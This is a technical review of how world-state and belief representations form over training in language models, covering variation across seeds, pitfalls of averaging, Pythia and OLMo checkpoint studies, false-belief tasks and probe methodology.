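The mean takes 8,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, although every run makes its whole gain in one step. The mean passes through scores, such as 85.5%, that no run ever has. A gradual mean curve therefore can't show that formation is gradual within a run. A high standard deviation between runs is a warning sign, but runs that improve gradually at different times would also spread apart, so researchers have to plot the individual curves. They can also line up the onsets of the curves before averaging them. Aligning noisy curves can create a false jump, so researchers should find the onsets with one half of the test data and average the scores on the other half.

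If three of the ten runs never jumped, the mean would level off at 90.9%, and a reader could mistake this for a slightly inaccurate representation in every run. Plotting the share of runs that have passed the onset threshold avoids this mistake, because the curve shows when runs formed the representation and what share of them eventually did.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found a similar effect across network sizes instead of training steps. The study trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to count or add, then tested them on longer sequences than those in training. As network size increased, mean accuracy on addition rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score jumped. Runs fell into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group, and the share in the high-scoring group grew gradually.

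The same study reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 80 different seeds, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. The seed mattered most at intermediate proportions, so a study that trains its networks well past the point where they start to succeed may find little variation. The 80 runs shared the rest of their starting weights, so fully independent runs might have differed more.

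### The individual Mess3 curves

Farrugia-Roberts plots all sixteen of his main Mess3 runs behind the mean, so readers can check whether the smooth average hides jumps at different steps. He mentions no run that failed to form the beliefs, but he doesn't report the onset steps, the spread between runs or the final error of each run. Onset would be hard to define for these curves because a power law has none, so the fitted exponent and the error at a fixed step would be more useful measures for each run.

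Averaging can also distort power laws. Suppose the probe error is $n^{-0.5}$ in one run and $n^{-1}$ in another. After a million steps the errors are 0.001 and 0.000001, so the mean comes almost entirely from the slower run. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the mean changes gradually from −0.75 to −0.5, although each run has a constant slope. The Mess3 curves seem to have stretches with different exponents, and the mean couldn't show whether the individual runs have them too. Averaging the logarithms of the errors would avoid this distortion.

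Some of the spread between the loss curves may come from the test data. Farrugia-Roberts subtracts a separate loss floor for each seed, which suggests that each run had its own test sequences. Testing every run on the same sequences would remove this source of variation. The drawings that show finer levels of the fractal appearing later in training are from one seed.

### How much a few successful runs can show

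If each run has a probability $p$ of failing to form the representation, sixteen independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^{16}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17.$$

If all sixteen Mess3 runs formed the representation, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. The second column below shows the same calculation for other numbers of runs.

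| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate still compatible | Chance that the next onset falls outside the range seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 16 | 17% | 12% |
| 59 | 5% | 3% |

The last column is about when the representation forms. All $n+1$ independent runs are equally likely to be the earliest, and equally likely to be the latest, so the new run is earlier or later than all $n$ previous runs with probability $2/(n+1)$. This holds for any distribution of onset steps, as long as no two runs tie.

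Claims about the order in which features form also need several runs. If features A and B were equally likely to form first, A would still come first in five out of five runs one time in 32. These limits apply only to new seeds in the same setup, since a different learning rate or network size could change the failure rate. Researchers may have other reasons to expect a result to repeat, such as a theory of how the network learns.

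### Fifty Pythia runs

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine new training runs to the original one for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each of the ten runs per size has 154 checkpoints over 143,000 steps.

In one study, researchers trained probes for seven properties of text, such as parts of speech and named entities, on a weighted mix of all the layers. The scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. Most then stayed stable, except in the smaller models. The plots show the mean and standard deviation of the ten runs, so they show the typical timing better than the shape of the rise within one run. None of the seven properties is a world state in the sense of a game board or a belief state.

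Van der Wal and colleagues also measured the timing of changes in the weights. They computed statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size, and fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The table gives the mean training step at which each change of state occurred and the spread across runs, excluding two unusual runs at the largest model size.

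| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

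The timing is very regular at the smaller sizes. The zero means only that the first change came at the same checkpoint in every run, and checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart. Part of this regularity could come from the learning-rate schedule, which was the same in every run, so the timing might vary under another schedule. The rate at which the probes' directions changed roughly followed the schedule, peaking near the end of the warm-up at about step 2,000.

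The two unusual runs had sudden spikes in training loss and drops in accuracy. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56% at that size. If the problem had nothing to do with size, two unusual runs out of fifty would still be at the same size about 18% of the time.

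The rule for finding these runs flagged any that scored more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size on a task. It works well when a single run fails, but if three of ten runs were equally bad and the other seven scored the same, the bad ones would be only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule would miss them. A study of world states should therefore look for clusters of runs as well as single outliers.

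Runs with similar accuracy can also differ in which questions they answer correctly. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, agreement with the original run peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspect that the early peak occurred because networks chose the same wrong answers. Similarly, two Othello networks could have the same average probe accuracy but make mistakes on different boards.

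The comparison with the original run may be flawed at the two smallest sizes. According to a third-party note on the released *Pythia* files, the original 14-million- and 31-million-parameter runs used training text with duplicates removed, while the nine new runs used the standard version. If so, some of the disagreement at those sizes comes from the data rather than the seeds.

### The same tokens in five runs

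In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter language model five times, with new starting weights and a new shuffle of the data each time. They tracked the loss on each of a million tokens across 222 checkpoints per run. The loss on many tokens rose or fell suddenly, and these changes often recurred in the other runs. A typical token's loss curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

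A token's learning time was the step at which its smoothed loss curve had fallen halfway from chance to its minimum. The logarithms of these times had a correlation of 0.84 between runs, so a pair of runs shared about 70% of the variation in log learning time. This means the runs learned the tokens in a similar order, but not necessarily at the same steps. If one run learned every token at exactly twice the step of another, the correlation would still be 1.

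The runs' predictions were most alike when they roughly matched single-token frequencies. They then grew less alike until they approached a five-gram model's predictions, and more alike for the rest of training. In another study, Michaelov and colleagues found the same order of n-gram stages in all six seeds of each of their three architectures. In the Pythia models they analysed, the seeds differed mainly in the first ten steps.

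Two runs may differ at a given step only because one is slightly behind the other. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, retrained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with a new seed and compared its loss with that of a public version. The losses differed by 0.287 at step 1,000 but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. If the loss was falling by 0.002 per step at step 1,000, a delay of about 140 steps would explain the first gap. Studies should therefore compare when runs reach the same score, as well as their scores at the same step.

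### Board games and grid worlds

Repeated runs are much rarer in the studies where the world state is known exactly.

| Study | Runs of the network | Finding that depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Farrugia-Roberts, main experiment | 16 | Belief error falls smoothly |
| Farrugia-Roberts, long experiment | 1 | Belief error rises after about 50 million steps |
| Jin and Rinard | 1 | The robot's state becomes easier to read in the last quarter of training |
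| Beckmann and colleagues | 1 | Legal moves become readable before the taxi's position |
| Rofin and colleagues, Othello | 1 | Direct training signal favours squares that affect the next move |
| Chawla and colleagues | 1 for each set of games | Two games share most of one board representation |

One training run is enough to show that something can happen. The order in which features form in the taxi network and the three phases of the Karel network are possible outcomes in this sense, but nobody has yet shown that they are typical.

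Li and colleagues repeated their Othello probing experiment 100 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of the probes' error rates was between 0.03 and 0.10 percentage points. They don't say that they retrained Othello-GPT each time, and the spread is so small that it probably comes from refitting the probes. The small spread supports their comparison of linear and nonlinear probes, but it doesn't show how much the board representation would vary between networks trained with different seeds.

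*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained language models with seven different architectures on Othello moves. It reports that all seven reached up to 99% accuracy, in some cases, on a test that matched their representations to board positions without labelled examples. This is evidence that Othello representations aren't specific to one network. But when architecture and seed change together, we can't tell which caused a difference in when the representation forms.

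### Separating starting weights from data order

Most repeated runs change both the starting weights and the data, so they show how much runs vary but not which change causes the variation. A researcher can separate the two causes by training one network for every combination of several weight seeds and several data seeds. The table gives invented onset steps, in thousands, for a three-by-three design.

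| | Data order A | Data order B | Data order C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Starting weights 2 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Starting weights 3 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 21 |
| Mean | 15 | 16 | 17 | 16 |

Changing the starting weights moves the mean onset by 10,000 steps, while changing the data order moves it by 2,000. A study that changed both seeds together might have trained only the three networks on the diagonal, with onsets at 10,000, 17,000 and 23,000 steps, and could not have separated the two effects. The same grid can help explain why the representation forms in some runs and not others. If every run with one set of starting weights failed and all the others succeeded, the starting weights would be the likely cause.

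Adding the row and column effects predicts every onset in the table to within 1,000 steps. Larger deviations could mean that some starting weights work well only with some data orders. They could also come from hardware, since the same program can give slightly different results on repeated runs. Training a few combinations twice with the same seeds would show how large the hardware effect is.

Part of such a grid exists. EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, the documentation for one of the released Pythia models, lists three 160-million-parameter runs that differ from the original only in data order and three that differ only in starting weights. Together with the original, they fill one row and one column of a four-by-four grid. These seven runs can show which seed matters more when the other stays at its original value. Testing whether the two interact would require runs that change both,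 and nine of those would complete the grid.

In the Pythia models, a new data seed changes the training sequences as well as their order, because the training software shuffles whole documents before joining them into sequences of fixed length. To test the effect of order alone, an experiment would have to build the sequences once and then shuffle them. Similarly, a Mess3 study could generate a fixed set of sequences in advance instead of drawing new ones for every batch.

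To find out when a run's timing becomes fixed, researchers could also save a network at step 5,000, before the representation forms, and continue training ten copies with different data orders. If all ten formed the representation at about the same step, the timing would have been largely settled by step 5,000. Starting the copies from earlier checkpoints would show how early it was settled.

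## World-state features in the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

Pythia and OLMo are families of general-purpose language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers have used these checkpoints to study grammar, factual recall and test performance. Few studies have tracked world state itself, such as where the objects in a story are after each sentence. The closest studies either measure the models' answers without probing their activations or probe for something simpler than a changing situation.

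### Sizes, token counts and first checkpoints

The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia models of ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each. Each training run took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model, at step 0 (before training), at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps.

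The Allen Institute for AI developed OLMo. The second generation, OLMo 2, has models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their main pretraining stage covers 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens, at least 13 times as many as a Pythia model was trained on. The institute also released checkpoints from a second stage of pretraining and from post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

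*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with recordings of human brain activity. The earliest checkpoint available for the study came after 1 billion tokens, only 0.025% of the way through the main stage of training. A Pythia model has trained on that many tokens by about step 480, and ten of its checkpoints come from before then. The table converts the timing of some early changes in Pythia into tokens.

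| Change in Pythia | Steps | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on text generated from single-token and pair frequencies reaches its first low point | 64 to 256 | 0.13 to 0.54 |
| The matrix that turns activations into token scores reorganises | 512 to 1,600 | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| Probe scores for parts of speech and similar properties rise quickly | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.1 to 21 |

If OLMo 2 followed the same timetable in tokens, the first change would be over before its first checkpoint. A late first checkpoint hides when and in what order the earlier features formed, as well as any early peak that had already faded. It also leaves researchers without an untrained baseline from the same run. They can substitute the same architecture with random weights, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) did with Llama-3.1-8B. Four kinds of probe for telling true statements from false ones had AUROCs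 between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network, compared with 1.0 on the trained one.

Skipping published checkpoints can also hide changes. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used ten checkpoints, spaced logarithmically from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. Each was trained on roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before, so the last gap covered about 60% of the main stage of training.

### Labels without a simulator

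Ordinary prose has no simulator, so researchers either have people label real text or generate passages from templates with known answers.

Ordinary text may contain little useful material. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) analysed news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, only 2.1% described something that had certainly not happened. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that truth in natural text correlates with style, topic and phrase frequency, so a probe for truth may detect one of those instead.

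Templates avoid some of these problems but can state the answer in the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a fully trained Llama model prompts such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to name the spatial relation. Linear probes were nearly perfect, but a probe could do as well by detecting only words such as "above". Othello transcripts, by contrast, never state the color of a disc.

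A harder test would use passages such as "The cup is on the tray. Ana carries the tray to the kitchen." The cup's new location follows from the two sentences, but neither states it. Because "kitchen" is the only room mentioned, researchers would still need to check that a probe given only the words does worse.

### Where David thinks the wine is

The most detailed study of how these models come to follow a situation during training is *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026). It uses the *false-belief task*, which psychologists developed to test whether someone can keep track of what another person believes.

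In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back, and the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". The right continuation is "garage", because David didn't see the move. In the matching true-belief passage, he watches Marta move the wine, so the right continuation is "fridge". Other versions end with "David goes to get the wine from the", which doesn't mention his beliefs.

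Twelve templates, varied in these ways and in the order in which they mention the two places, gave 192 passages. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the starting and final locations:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log_2\frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}.$$

A positive value counts as correct in a false-belief passage and wrong in a true-belief one. A model that always preferred the final location would score 0% on false beliefs and 100% on true ones, or 50% overall, which is chance.

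Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints of the three OLMo 2 models and of Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. All the Pythia models and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed at chance throughout training. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models rose above chance towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. In a statistical model of the results, size helped only in combination with large amounts of training data.

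The OLMo 2 and Pythia models differ in architecture and training text as well as token count, so comparing the two families can't isolate the effect of more data. The late improvement within the larger OLMo 2 models is better evidence that the amount of training mattered.

Rivière and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the pretraining checkpoints. Converting accuracy into how often each model preferred the starting location makes the pattern easier to see. An ideal model would prefer the starting location 100% of the time in the false-belief columns and 0% of the time in the true-belief columns.

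| Model | False belief, "thinks" (%) | True belief, "thinks" (%) | False belief, no "thinks" (%) | True belief, no "thinks" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 67.5 | 49.7 | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 61.8 | 46.2 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 51.9 | 48.4 | 41.6 | 45.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 39.9 | 39.8 | 28.8 | 31.9 |

With "thinks" in the last sentence, the largest model chose the starting location 18 points more often when David hadn't seen the move than when he had. Without the word, the difference was 8 points. Pythia 12B showed almost no difference with "thinks" and a small one in the wrong direction without it.

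The word "thinks" had a larger effect than David's knowledge. It made OLMo 2 13B choose the starting location 38 points more often in false-belief passages and 28 points more often in true-belief passages, where that answer is wrong. The model seems to have learned, in part, that "thinks" tends to introduce a mistaken belief.

Late in pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief passages without "thinks" and fell suddenly on true-belief passages with "thinks". A greater tendency to name the starting location would explain both changes, so some of the late gain may not reflect better tracking of beliefs. Rivière and colleagues sampled checkpoints logarithmically, which leaves late checkpoints far apart, so the changes could have been more gradual than they look. By the last checkpoint of the main stage, accuracy on false-belief passages without "thinks"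 was slightly above chance, and post-training improved it markedly.

### Preconditions for tracking beliefs

To answer correctly by following the story, a model would need to represent where the wine started, where it ended up and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested for this *situation model* with 768 more test items, made by adding four kinds of question to each passage, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the".

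OLMo 2 13B generally improved on these questions before it improved on the false-belief task, and it reached higher accuracy on them. This held for questions about where the object started, where it ended and who moved it. We would expect this order if knowing the basic facts supports reasoning about beliefs, but one ability coming first doesn't show that the other depends on it. The passages also state the locations directly, so a model could answer some of the questions by copying a place name from the right sentence.

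The situation model had large gaps. OLMo 2 13B could not reliably identify who had put the object in its starting place, and throughout pretraining it favoured the character who moved it later. The bias remained at the final checkpoint of the main stage, even with questions reworded to differ only in the relevant place.

They also asked where the character who moved the object would look for it. Marta always knows where the wine is, so the answer is always the final location. When the question used "thinks", OLMo 2 13B tended to choose the starting location. It was also less accurate when David held a false belief, although his belief doesn't affect Marta's. In the researchers' regression, the coefficient for "thinks" was −3.19 in base-2 log-odds, or about a ninefold fall in the odds of the right answer.

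All of this evidence comes from the models' answers. A probe for the wine's location, trained at each checkpoint and applied after each sentence, would show whether the model's representation of that location changed when Marta moved the wine. Rivière and colleagues did not train such probes, so their study shows when the models became able to answer, but a representation of the story could have formed earlier.

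Other studies of models' answers also suggest that models learn to read facts from a passage fairly early in training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and two other models on 91 simple tasks, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. Copying came first, then simple string operations, then extracting stated facts and working out what pronouns refer to. Logic, general knowledge and multistep arithmetic came later.

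The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The order was consistent only when progress was measured against fixed thresholds, not against each model's own best score. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, so models failing to learn the same tasks could raise the correlation.

One of the composite tasks comes close to tracking a state. In the passage, Nora gives 3 apples to Ben and Ben gives 1 to Li, and the model has to judge whether Ben received apples first. Liu, Sun and colleagues sampled checkpoints roughly every 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 Pythia steps, so their study is better suited to comparing tasks learned at widely separated points in training than to pinpointing when any one task was learned.

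### Outputs that lag behind activations

The date at which a model starts to give the right answer also depends on its *readout*, the matrix that converts the final activations into token scores. If $h$ is the final activation vector and $w_v$ the matrix's row for token $v$, the score for that token is

$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v.$$

Training changes both a model's activations and its readout. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in Pythia by combining activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. After the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". The final checkpoint's readout, applied to the same activations, scored "are" higher.

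Linear probes could tell whether the subject was singular or plural at checkpoints where neither the model's own readout nor one from any other intermediate checkpoint reliably ranked the right verb first. He and colleagues compared their probes with probes on the untrained network, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. They also trained small networks with readouts that learned at different speeds. A faster readout closed the gap between the probes and the network's answers sooner and barely changed the final loss, although they trained each network only once.

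The information can still have reached the output scores, as in Ravulapalli and Chadha's two-answer example. Pythia's vocabulary has far more tokens than its final activations have numbers, so the full set of scores generally determines those activations. The gap means only that the model ranked the two relevant tokens in the wrong order.

The readout of the Pythia models reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, long before the false-belief results improved in OLMo 2. A lagging readout is therefore unlikely to explain the late false-belief results, but it could distort estimates of when abilities appear if they emerge in the first few billion tokens. Subject number is a grammatical property, so the result from He and colleagues doesn't show when world-state representations form either.

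### Truth in Pythia-6.9B

Truth has the best published probe curve of any world-state feature. Ravfogel and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on groups of four factual statements. The first three statements in each group were either all true or all false, and the researchers used a linear probe to distinguish the two cases. They also measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, and how much more uncertain its prediction was after false statements than after true ones.

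| Step | Correct completions (%) | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 130,000 | 85.8 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

A probe with no information to decode should score about 0.5, so the 0.383 at step 0 suggests that the measurement is noisy or biased. The dip at step 130,000 is smaller than that discrepancy, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the representation faded. From a baseline of 0.5, the probe's score reached 10% of its total gain somewhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000, and 90% between steps 40,000 and 60,000. The rise was therefore gradual, with the step count growing by a factor of 13 to 60 between those two points.

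The gradual rise contrasts with the small networks in the same study. Each training sequence there contained a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. Whether a sequence was a "true" one is a hidden variable behind the tokens, and a network that infers it from the first pair can predict the last attribute better. If a share $\rho$ of sequences are true and there are many possible attributes, the saving on that attribute is

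$$-\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

This is 0.69 nats when half the sequences are true, but only 0.056 when 99% are, as in the main experiments. Averaged over five seeds, the networks memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. They began to encode truth linearly only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt.

In Pythia the two stages overlapped. By step 3,000, the extra uncertainty had reached 42% of its final value, while correct completions had reached only 28% of theirs. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the stages overlap in a large model because new facts appear throughout its training. They present their small network as one possible explanation, and they found no evidence that the specific mechanism behind its truth signal operates in Pythia.

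*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that they worked almost as well on its post-trained versions. Because the comparison starts from the finished base model, it doesn't show whether the truth direction stayed the same during pretraining.

### Capitals, coordinates and word frequencies

Facts about places, such as the capital of France, don't change as a passage unfolds. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when representations of such facts become linear in the first-generation OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used 24 relations, such as a country's largest city, a country's currency and a company's chief executive.

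For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate one linear function that turns the model's activations for the subject into those from which it predicts the answer:

$$o \approx W s + b.$$

They then tested whether they could use the function to change the model's answer. For example, an edit to the activations for "Miles Davis" should make the model say that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is the relation's *causality* score. They measured it at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and counted how often each subject and its answer had appeared together in the training sequences up to each checkpoint.

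Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with these joint counts, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count alone and 0.59 for the answer's. Both early and late in training, average causality was above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 times for the smaller one. At some checkpoints the linear function worked before the model was reliable. For foods and their countries of origin, for example, causality was 65% and accuracy was 42%. But for stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times on average, causality was 44% although accuracy was 84%.

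The threshold implies that a relation's onset depends mainly on how quickly its examples accumulate. If a pair appears 50,000 times at a steady rate over 2 trillion tokens, it passes 1,000 after 40 billion tokens, just before the first checkpoint that Merullo and colleagues tested. A pair that appears 2,000 times passes 1,000 halfway through the run. The timing is therefore weak evidence of how hard the relation is to learn. The evidence from the counts is also correlational, since nobody retrained the models with the frequencies changed.

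*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) trained linear regressions on the activations of fully trained Llama-2 and Pythia models to predict the latitude and longitude of named places and the dates of events. The representations improved through the early layers and levelled off about halfway through the network. No one appears to have repeated the experiment across training checkpoints, although the Pythia checkpoints would make this simple. Doing so would show when models learn fixed facts about places and dates, but not when they learn to track an object that moves during a story.

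### Features found without labels

Researchers can also look for features without choosing them in advance. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens using a *crosscoder*, which learns a single dictionary of activation directions for several checkpoints so that a feature can be followed across them. Early features responded to particular tokens, and later ones to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. Features continued to develop after accuracy had levelled off.

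*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) followed features over 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, using 14,042 exam questions from 57 subjects. Grammar and exam topics are useful for studying how concepts form, but a feature that responds to physics questions doesn't encode the state of anything those questions describe. A crosscoder could in principle find a feature for an object's location, but researchers would need passages with known locations to recognise it.

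### Three phases of overall geometry

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the shape of the activations as a whole. They ran text through checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token of each sequence. If direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the variance in these activations, their *effective rank* is

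$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Four directions with equal shares of the variance have an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

| Phase | Effective rank | What happened at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Fell quickly | The learning rate rose, and the models produced repetitive text |
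| "Entropy-seeking" | Grew two- to threefold | Predictions came to match the frequencies of short runs of tokens |
| "Compression-seeking" | Fell again | Accuracy on factual questions continued to improve |

The same sequence appeared in both families, at several model sizes and in the middle and last layers. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the rank later showed signs of rising and falling again, so longer runs may have more than three phases.

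Effective rank can't show whether a model represents a given world state, because it doesn't depend on which input produced which activations. If a researcher shuffled the activation vectors among the inputs, the effective rank would stay the same, but the accuracy of a probe for the wine's location would fall to chance.

Conversely, a new feature can form with little change in effective rank. If a model with an effective rank of 100 gained a direction that held 0.1% of the variance, its effective rank would rise only to about 100.3, but a linear probe might read that direction almost perfectly.

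Li, Agrawal and colleagues provide evidence that the directions with the most variance aren't the most important for a task. They removed the ten highest-variance directions from each finished model's activations and tested it on science questions. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy barely changed, from 0.896 to 0.893. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.202.

The timing doesn't help identify a feature either, because grammar, factual knowledge and many other things improve during the same billions of tokens. A world-state feature that formed during the second phase would coincide with the growth in effective rank even if it contributed nothing to that growth.
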